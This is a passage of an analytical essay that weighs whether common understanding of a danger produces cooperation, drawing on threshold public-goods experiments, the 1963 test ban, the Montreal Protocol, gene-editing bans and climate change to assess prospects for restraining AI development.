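Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about the danger. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pot and could buy up to ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the pot held fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. A separate €20, which the students could not spend on chips, ensured that nobody lost their own money.

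Before buying chips, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges and knew they were not binding. The students then made their actual contributions in a single round. Afterwards, a computerised spinning wheel settled anything that was uncertain while the students watched.

| What was uncertain | Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
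|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others, but contributed about half as much. Of those uncertain about the threshold alone, 82 percent gave less than they had pledged. When students knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one member gave far less than pledged. The follow-up questionnaire suggests that proposals and pledges became unreliable when the threshold was unknown because students used their proposals to get others to contribute. Some also thought a target below 200 would be more believable than the 200 that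 would have guaranteed safety.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was far more than a student could save by holding back contributions.

The students who failed had all received the same instructions. They knew that a threshold existed, that fewer than 100 chips would certainly bring the loss and that 200 would certainly prevent it. They understood nearly everything about the danger except where it began, yet no group avoided the loss. This counts against the claim that understanding a danger is enough to make people act, even when that understanding is common knowledge.

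### Why an uncertain threshold restores free-riding

Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players have each put in 15 chips. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and return €0.75. Withholding one expensive chip saves 95 cents, net of its 5-cent return, but triggers the €15 loss. Every player's contribution is decisive, so a player who trusts the others to contribute does better by paying. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the theoretical paper behind the games, Barrett describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement.

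Now suppose the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, all equally likely, and the group is on course for the full 200 chips. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1. The chance of catastrophe rises by one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average, and the lost return costs another 5 cents, so the player ends up 80 cents better off. But the missing chip costs each of the ten players 20 cents, so the group loses €2 to save €1. Every player has the same incentive to leave out a chip, which puts the group back in a prisoner's dilemma.

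If the threshold range is *R* chips wide, the last expensive chip is worth 0.05 + 15/*R* euros to the player who buys it. This covers its €1 price only if *R* is below about 15.8. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation is possible when the range is narrower than this and collapses when it is wider.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with three new ranges and 300 more students. They reused the earlier game's data for the known threshold and the widest range. The average threshold was always 150.

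| Threshold | Value of the last expensive chip to its buyer | Average total contributed | Players who kept their pledge | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10; one had a 7% chance |

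Between the second and third rows, widening the range of possible thresholds by five chips at each end cut contributions by almost a quarter, and no group in the third row reached even 140, the lowest possible threshold. If those groups had contributed as much as the groups in the second row, they would have had about a two-in-three chance of safety. The theory was too pessimistic in predicting that players beyond the dividing line would contribute nothing, since many still bought their cheap chips.

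### Late warnings, unequal players and more talk

The uncertainty never changed in those one-off games. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether better information could help a group that started out uncertain. The study recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia for a ten-round game with six players to a group. Each player had $40 and would lose 90 percent of whatever remained if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After round five, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to either $84–156 or $108–132.

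The narrow warning worked better than the wide one. Groups that received it contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 in groups that stayed uncertain throughout, and their average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 61 percent, compared with 42 percent. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference in contributions after the warning was statistically significant, but the difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not. With the wide warning, that chance was 38 percent. Groups that knew the threshold from the start had a 90 percent success rate, though Hurlstone and colleagues tested them later and did not assign them at random.

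The 42 percent figure is weaker evidence of free-riding than it looks. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that when the range was $0–240, a perfectly cooperative group that cared only about its average winnings would have contributed about $107 and been safe just 44 percent of the time. Guaranteeing safety would have cost the players everything they had. The groups that stayed uncertain came close to the best joint result, but the wide-warning groups fell short of theirs, giving an average of $109 when the best joint contribution had risen to $156. Even after the narrow warning, only two groups in ten reached the $132 that guaranteed safety, although it would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

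Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which an uncertain threshold still produced more cooperation than no threshold. A vague warning of catastrophe may therefore get people to do more, but still much less than safety requires. Dannenberg and colleagues found that uncertainty hurt cooperation most when players did not know the odds of the different thresholds. That condition looks closest to the situation with AI, where experts have not agreed on a probability distribution.

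Other experiments made the players unequal. In a game by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, the software made three "poor" players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three "rich" players contributed nothing. When players could then choose freely, the rich still gave much less. Letting players announce their intentions greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. Without such a signal, inequality can leave the poorest players carrying the burden, a pattern that both *Resource heterogeneity* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* report in games with unequal starting money.

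In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, communication improved results by helping cooperative players keep going when their group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders. If the same is true of AI developers, a public campaign might strengthen the resolve of cautious developers without changing what the most reckless one does.

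### What players do when they know that others know

The threshold games gave everyone in a group the same information. Other experiments kept the facts fixed and varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker reported the best-known set in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014). The paper covered four experiments and 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

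The players took the parts of a butcher and a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs, and that was worthwhile only when the price of hot dogs was high. The experimenters then changed how the news of a high price arrived:

- With private knowledge, a messenger told one player, who had no idea whether the other knew.
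- With shared knowledge, the player also learned that the other knew. In one version the other player knew this in turn, but the chain stopped there.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everybody.

In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15 percent of players tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that Pinker later gave the figures in a lecture as about 10 percent, just under half and about 90 percent. Cooperation succeeds only if both partners try, so shared and common knowledge differ more in how often cooperation succeeds than in how often players attempt it. If partners choose independently, they succeed 25 percent of the time when each tries half the time,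 and 72 percent of the time when each tries 85 percent of the time.

This is good evidence for part of Harris's argument. The price was the same in every condition, and making it public still changed what people did. But this was an assurance game, so the result may not hold in a prisoner's dilemma. The loudspeaker also announced an opportunity that nobody had reason to doubt, and announcing a disputed danger may have less effect on what people do.

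*Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies with 5,580 participants. People were more likely to contribute when the threshold was common knowledge than when they knew it privately. Players' forecasts of how many others would contribute, and their confidence in those forecasts, statistically accounted for the effect. Common knowledge of the threshold seems to help largely by making others' contributions easier to predict.

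Lewis's account of common knowledge also has some experimental support. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos of two security guards who both saw a coffee spill. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants agreed that the guards could justifiably hold an 18-level belief about each other's beliefs. When each guard watched from hiding, 17.5 percent still agreed, although neither guard knew that the other had seen anything.

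Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, ran three coordination experiments with 802 people and found that players often acted as if they had common knowledge when they had only a few levels of shared knowledge, even though the mistake cost them money. A worried AI developer could likewise assume that its rivals are obviously worried too, and hold back alone.

### How far the results carry over to AI

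The players in the threshold games were mostly students and other people on a university campus, and they stood to lose at most tens of euros or dollars. Each condition had only about ten groups. The players also received their money immediately. Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later game by Milinski's team in which cooperation weakened when the reward came weeks later, and weakened further when the benefit went to future generations. In Environment for Development's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that real negotiations are more complex than their game, though they think the basic incentive problem is the same.

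The dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on the stakes, as does the rule of thumb that people must know a threshold to within about 10 percent. The line is the loss from catastrophe divided by the net cost of the last chip, or €15 divided by €0.95. With a loss of €95, the same formula would allow cooperation even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. If an AI catastrophe would be vastly worse than what developers would lose by holding back, they might in theory cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. Persuading them of how bad it would be could then partly make up for that uncertainty. However, these experiments did not test losses on that scale, and the prize for winning a race gives developers a reason not to hold back.

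The experimenters also guaranteed that a threshold existed and told players its possible range. Nobody can do that for AI. There may be no single level of capability at which control fails, and different dangers may arise at different levels. A campaign could convince everyone that superintelligence would be catastrophic and still leave each developer believing that its own next model is safely below the dangerous level. Like a player considering one more chip in the game, each developer would be right to think that its next step probably makes no difference.

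Governments could agree on a limit anyway, but an agreed limit does not have the force of a natural threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues told their players that the average proposal would count as the group's agreed target, and the groups facing wide uncertainty still fell short of it. A player loses nothing by crossing an agreed limit unless catastrophe happens to lie just beyond it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when there is no credible natural penalty, countries have to create one themselves. Their main example is the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

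## What was known when countries agreed on nuclear tests, ozone and gene editing

Countries have sometimes managed to cooperate where most players in the threshold games could not. In all three of Harris's precedents, people first saw clearly what a technology was doing and then agreed to restrain it. That order is roughly right for nuclear tests, although some of the heaviest testing took place after the danger was clear and before countries agreed to limits. Countries agreed to the ozone treaty before they had proof of what the chemicals were doing. China had a rule against implanting edited embryos long before editing them was easy, but a scientist later broke it.

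### Nuclear tests: nine years from Bravo to the treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents. One of them, the American Bravo test in the Pacific at the end of February 1954, was almost twice as powerful as expected. Its radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crew member's death. By May, American military analysts had concluded that a bomb of that size could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

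The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health. Its internal studies were less reassuring, especially about strontium-90 in food. The body treats this radioactive element like calcium, so it collects in bones and teeth. The public learned of the contamination anyway. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Baby Tooth Survey found a marked increase in strontium-90 in children born after large-scale testing. Nobody could yet say how many people the fallout was killing. In 2001, a government study tentatively put the American death toll at more than 11,000.

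Up to this point the history fits Harris's account well. Burr and Montford credit concern about fallout with creating a politically influential protest movement. In 1954 Eisenhower complained to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, publicly supported a test ban. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests, and later that year the three powers began a moratorium that lasted nearly three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

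The testing moratorium then collapsed, although nobody had learned anything reassuring about fallout. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The following month it exploded a 50-megaton bomb (ADST, *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 2016). The United States also resumed testing, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that understanding a danger is enough to make countries act on it. The danger of fallout was public by then, and the two governments had spent three years negotiating about tests, so each had good reason to think that the other understood it too.

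The talks had stalled over verification. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the American government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, then for 8 to 10, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three at the end of 1962. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear is an example of the obstacle to arms control that Coe and Vaynman describe.

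A scientific mistake widened the gap. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that underground tests would be much harder to identify than an international conference of experts had concluded the previous summer. The new analysis greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that a review didn't find the error for years. Better shared knowledge about detection might have helped the negotiators, who already knew enough about fallout.

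They finally reached agreement by leaving underground tests out. The idea was not new. Eisenhower had proposed banning only atmospheric tests in April 1959, and the Soviets rejected it because they wanted a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev went on dismissing limited agreements until the late spring of 1963. Since both governments knew about fallout throughout those four years, it cannot by itself explain why he changed his mind. Burr and Montford point to several other influences:

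- The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both more interested in a treaty.
- Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had exchanged secret messages, and Khrushchev admired a speech that Kennedy gave in June 1963 calling for an easing of tensions.
- Each side wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers and worried most about China, while the Soviets worried about West Germany.

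The three powers signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remain legal as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, as the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that the powers signed without having agreed on any verification regime. Harris told his TED audience that people "worked hard to create infrastructure for mutual monitoring and enforcement". Negotiators did work hard at it, but each country had to rely on its own instruments. Those could detect atmospheric tests well enough, which is largely why the treaty covers them.

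Underground testing then became routine. Opposition from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff could have led the Senate to reject the treaty, and they accepted it only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. China, the country Kennedy most wanted to restrain, exploded its first bomb 14 months after the signing and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success, but they also think it helped the superpowers develop new weapons. The campaign had made the problem of fallout clear to people, and the treaty addressed that problem. The arms race continued through underground tests, which did not contaminate milk with strontium.

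### Ozone: a treaty signed before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. They drift up to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The main dates below come from *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), the Senate testimony of the chief American negotiator, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont, the largest CFC producer.

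| Date | What scientists reported | What governments and companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone | Congress holds hearings |
| 1975–77 | The theory remains disputed | Johnson Wax drops CFCs from its aerosols; Congress allows regulation without conclusive proof |
| 1980 | A National Academy of Sciences report has predicted a 16% loss of ozone | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes wider limits; producers and users organise against them |
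| 1982–83 | New reports cut the estimate to 2–4% | DuPont has stopped funding its research on substitutes |
| May 1985 | British scientists report that springtime ozone over Antarctica is about 40% below its 1960s level | Governments have just agreed a framework treaty in Vienna |
| September 1986 | The cause of the Antarctic "hole" is still in dispute | DuPont and the main industry alliance accept international limits |
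| September 1987 | An expedition is collecting evidence in Antarctica | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC production by 2000 |
| March 1988 | An international panel confirms losses over the northern hemisphere and blames CFCs | DuPont announces a complete phase-out within a week |
| June 1990 | Evidence of damage continues to grow | Countries agree in London to end CFC production by 2000 |

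Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer before the science was fully clear. Benedick told the senators that, at the time of the negotiations, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and the few available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had fallen. Most scientists treated the Antarctic hole as an anomaly because it did not fit their models. The protocol covers effects "resulting or likely to result" from human activity, a phrase that Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) interprets as acknowledging uncertainty.

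Harris could reply that clarity does not require proof, since people might agree that a risk is unacceptable while scientists still argue about its size. Benedick says that governments eventually judged the risk of waiting too great. This is a better reading of the case, but that judgment was not widely shared. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed strong controls, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that this was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution".

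The American government was divided too. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed the deeper cuts. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June 1987, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery", but mentions lobbying by the secretary of state, George Shultz, and a study by the president's economic advisers, who were sceptical at first. The advisers calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States and that the benefits would be roughly 100 times the costs.

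The White House deliberately did not publicise the decision. If understanding was decisive at this stage, it was the understanding of one president and a few officials, which no announcement had made common knowledge.

Scholars disagree about how much the wider public mattered. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, cites an American poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, with fewer than half of respondents seriously concerned about it. He also notes that newspapers wrote little about ozone between 1977 and 1985. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the image of a "hole" frightened people in a way that a "decreasing trend" could not have, and that it broke the political stalemate. Pielke's newspaper figures end in the year the hole was discovered, so they don't cover the reaction to it. The poll is stronger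 evidence, and it suggests that ozone was never a leading public worry, though a country can act on a low-ranked concern if the opposition is weak enough.

The public may have had more effect a decade earlier, when shoppers bought fewer CFC aerosols. American sales fell so fast after 1975 that producers were left with too much capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than ten years. By the mid-1980s DuPont no longer made much money on the CFCs it was defending. It had identified possible replacements in the 1970s, but customers would not pay for them while CFCs were legal. International limits would create a market for new chemicals, which DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price of CFCs and with fewer competitors.

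DuPont's executives preferred to say that they had followed the science, which was partly true. In 1986, two of the company's scientists reviewed the evidence and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. But the company backed international limits before outside proof existed, and it continued to resist steep cuts. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a letter to the Senate in which DuPont's chairman saw no need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". DuPont had both scientific and commercial reasons to support some regulation, so the case cannot show whether knowledge alone would have led the company to do so.

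The law had also changed the choice facing American companies. In 1977 Congress authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. In 1987 the State Department warned that if the treaty talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to impose cuts on American producers alone. With continued inaction unlikely, DuPont was choosing between an international regime and a stricter domestic one that would spare its European competitors, and it chose the first. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that the leading chemical firms helped to shape governments' positions. European companies did so quite directly. Benedick's team came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

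### Replacing CFCs as a redirection

The protocol became a phase-out of CFCs, but nobody had to give up refrigerators. Mostly, companies changed how they made things. Once they knew the CFC market would shrink, they could profit from research into alternatives, and within four months several hundred industry representatives were attending a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T announced a circuit-board cleaner derived from citrus fruit. Other electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

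In the terms of the AI debate, the protocol was both a ban and a redirection. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the problem to a chicken and an egg because there could be no substitutes without regulation, and many people thought regulation was impossible without the promise of substitutes. A campaign that asked governments to choose between prohibiting CFCs and improving refrigeration would have misdescribed the successful policy, which did both.

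Redirection created new problems. Some of the first substitutes still damaged ozone, and Congress limited them in 1990 over DuPont's objections. Others, the hydrofluorocarbons, did not damage ozone but trapped heat, and in 2016 countries agreed in Kigali to phase those down as well. Countries could adapt the protocol to these problems because it required regular reviews by expert panels. By Benedick's count, the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. A scientific assessment in 2022 found the ozone layer on course to recover within decades.

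The ozone negotiators knew of no deadline after which it would be too late to act, although Harris says the world acted "just before we would have lost our ability to act forever" and Benedick calls the outcome "a near thing". They did not even know how much chlorine was dangerous. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, but once it passed about two parts per billion, a threshold nobody had predicted, ozone collapsed.

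This looks like the condition in which every one of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed. The outcome probably differed because the payoffs did. In the laboratory, buying another expensive chip left a player worse off. The American government expected to gain about a hundred times what the first cuts would cost, counting only deaths avoided among its own citizens. This gave it far less reason to leave the work to others, and the protocol's trade restrictions made other countries less tempted to do so.

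### Gene editing: two national prohibitions and no treaty

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. Harris says that after the risk of "off-target effects" (unintended changes elsewhere in the genome) became clear, "even the US and China coordinated to prevent that kind of research".

China's prohibition is older than that. Two ministries issued guidelines in 2003 that barred researchers from implanting edited embryos, as Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* notes. This was about a decade before scientists demonstrated CRISPR, the tool that made editing cheap and easy.

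The closest thing to the coordination Harris describes happened in 2015. That April, a team in Guangzhou reported the first editing of human embryos, which were not viable, and found many off-target changes. In December, the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organising committee declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from edited embryos until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. Chinese and American scientists publicly endorsed this position together, but the hosts were academies rather than governments, and the statement was not binding.

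On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that his team had helped to produce gene-edited babies. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025) reports that he had altered three embryos to try to make them immune to HIV and used them to start pregnancies. By then the dangers were well known, leading scientists had jointly warned about them, and China had a rule against what he did. Sixth Tone explains that officials do not always apply ministry guidelines evenly, particularly in regions with more freedom to pursue economic growth. Common knowledge among scientists also does little to restrain one who disagrees with the rest.

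He Jiankui served three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and the Chinese government responded with much stronger laws. The civil code of 2020 tightened the rules on gene editing. A change to the criminal code then made it an offence to implant an edited embryo, and BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls this change retrospective legislation. In July 2024 an official guideline stated, "Any clinical research involving germline genome editing is irresponsible and not permitted" (quoted in Wei, 2024, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*). *China's ethics guidelines* (Zhang, 2024) counts this as at least the fourth national version of the ban in recent years. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) credits the scandal with speeding up the legislation, which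 clearer evidence about off-target effects had not done.

The United States adopted a similar prohibition separately. In December 2015 Congress put a clause in its annual spending law that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. Harris is right that both countries show restraint, but wrong to call it coordination between them. Neither country made its prohibition on gene-edited babies depend on the other's, and no treaty links the two. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* (2022) describes global governance as limited.

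Restraint on gene-edited babies is also easier than the restraint an arms race requires. A government that expects no advantage from them doesn't need to know what its rival is doing. Holding back may have been each country's best choice whatever the others did, in which case restraint didn't depend on common knowledge.

The two countries also have not prevented the research itself. On 1 June 2026 a Columbia University team posted the first results of base editing in human embryos, a more precise technique than those before it. In *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑*, a report for *China Science Daily*, Wang (2026) explains that the older tools could cause edited embryos to lose chromosomes. Later that month a Cambridge University team published a second base-editing study, in which it grew embryos for about a week to learn how they develop. In *人类胚胎又进行基因编辑，这次为揭示发育秘密*, an article on that study, Wang (2026) reports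 Joy Zhang's view that the world still has no common standard for which kinds of embryo editing to allow.

Clearer knowledge may end up loosening the restraint on embryo editing, because better tools weaken a prohibition whose main justification is that the tools are unsafe. Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, founded the New York company Origin Genomics in March 2026 to correct serious inherited diseases in embryos. The title of Kleeman's (2026) profile of Tie, *'There is no way to stop this'*, expresses the same belief in inevitability that Harris wants people to give up. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might loosen the American rules. The rules had not changed by late September 2026, when Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported that Tie's company hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

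### The conditions that helped agreement

| | Nuclear tests | CFCs | Heritable gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Each side could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments, but not all underground ones | A few large companies made most CFCs and already reported their output | Very weak; the world learned of He's work after the births |
| Number of actors | Three states signed first; France and China stayed out | Fewer than half a dozen major producers, and eventually every country | Any capable laboratory with access to a fertility clinic |
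| Substitutes | Underground testing | Other chemicals and processes | Screening embryos, for most families at risk |
| Visibility of harm | Radioactivity in milk and children's teeth | None until the Antarctic "hole" | A handful of children, with the harm still uncertain |

Visible harm helped put nuclear tests and ozone on the agenda, but people did not have to understand the harm well. The ozone hole alarmed the public while scientists were still arguing about its cause. The terms of the agreements depended more on whether countries could verify compliance. In 1963, negotiators banned only the tests they could detect.

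The number of actors mainly affected whether restraint held. Three governments could stop their own atmospheric tests but not China's. Countries negotiating over CFCs had to bring in poorer nations whose consumption was growing quickly, and in 1990 they did so by agreeing on a fund to help those nations pay for the transition. In gene editing, a single determined scientist was able to break the rule.

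All three cases ended in at least partial restraint, which is presumably why Harris chose them, so they cannot show how often countries fail to act on a well-understood danger. Even the ozone treaty, the best of the three, may be a poor guide. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre calls it "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular" in the title of her study, *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

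The availability of substitutes may be the condition for agreement that is hardest to reproduce with AI. The nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests but went on designing weapons, and CFC producers switched to selling other chemicals, so both kept most of what they wanted. Frontier AI has few leading developers, as CFC production did, and its largest data centres are easier to find than a laboratory that edits embryos. But a company or government that wants superintelligence for the power it would bring wants exactly what a ban would prohibit. It would give that up only if it considered some narrower kind of AI nearly as valuable, or feared that a rival's superintelligence would be worse than having none.

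## What climate change and social media show about knowledge without action

The claim that understanding is enough needs testing against dangers that people understood but did little about. Climate change is the obvious case, and social media, Harris's own example of failure, is another.

### What people knew about the climate, and what emissions did

In 1979 a panel of the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. Governments signed a treaty in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Three years later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2021 it said humans were unequivocally responsible for warming.

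The public largely believes in climate change and supports action on it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study in 63 countries, found that belief in climate change averaged 85.7 percent, with very little variation between countries, and that support for climate policies averaged 72.2 percent. In the Global Climate Change Survey, 89 percent of people wanted their government to do more.

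Emissions rose anyway. The world released about 23 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels in 1990. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for this year, 0.4 percent less than last year, partly because the conflict in Iran has cut oil use. Deforestation and other land-use changes bring the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, more than in any earlier year (Katz-Rosene, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, 2026). The UN Environment Programme now considers a breach of the 1.5°C limit "inevitable" (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). Current pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026).

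This is strong evidence against the claim that understanding alone leads to action, although growth in total CO2 emissions has slowed, from 1.7 percent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 percent a year over the past decade. The weaker claim that understanding makes action more likely could still be true.

### Why understanding did so little

Free-riding is the standard explanation for why countries that know about climate change don't act on it. Suppose a country with 1 percent of the world's people spends $10 billion on cutting its emissions, and the cuts prevent $50 billion of damage spread evenly over the world. The world gains $40 billion overall, but the country gets back only $0.5 billion, so it loses $9.5 billion. If its scientists discover that the cuts prevent $200 billion of damage, the country still loses $8 billion. The cuts would have to prevent $1 trillion of damage before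 the country broke even by acting alone. This problem barely arose for the United States with ozone, because American officials expected the first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals to repay the country about a hundredfold.

The costs of cutting emissions also fall heavily on a few. Oil exporters and coal regions stand to lose their main income, while everyone else gains a little, so the losers have more reason to organise. The UN climate talks give them extra power because decisions need consensus. Delegates at COP31, the annual summit held in Antalya in November 2026, already understood climate change. Even so, a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels, and the conference ended without an overall agreement (European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026)).

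Cooperation on climate change is also harder because people pay for emission cuts now, while many of those who benefit are not yet born. In Milinski's laboratory work, players cooperated less when the benefits went to future generations.

None of these obstacles goes away when people understand the danger better. More clarity is a natural remedy for organised doubt, though, because campaigns of this kind work by reducing clarity. Exxon's own scientists had been projecting global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Such campaigns may have mattered a great deal in the 1990s, when governments could have started cutting emissions from a much lower level. They explain less about the present, when belief in climate change is high everywhere and emissions are still at a record high.

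Another explanation, and the one that matters most for Harris, is that people may understand the danger without knowing that others do.

### Two-thirds who think they are a minority

The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk ran the Global Climate Change Survey in 2021 and 2022. Their interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their monthly income to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots they thought would do the same. Sixty-nine percent said they would give, while the average guess for compatriots was 43 percent (Our World in Data).

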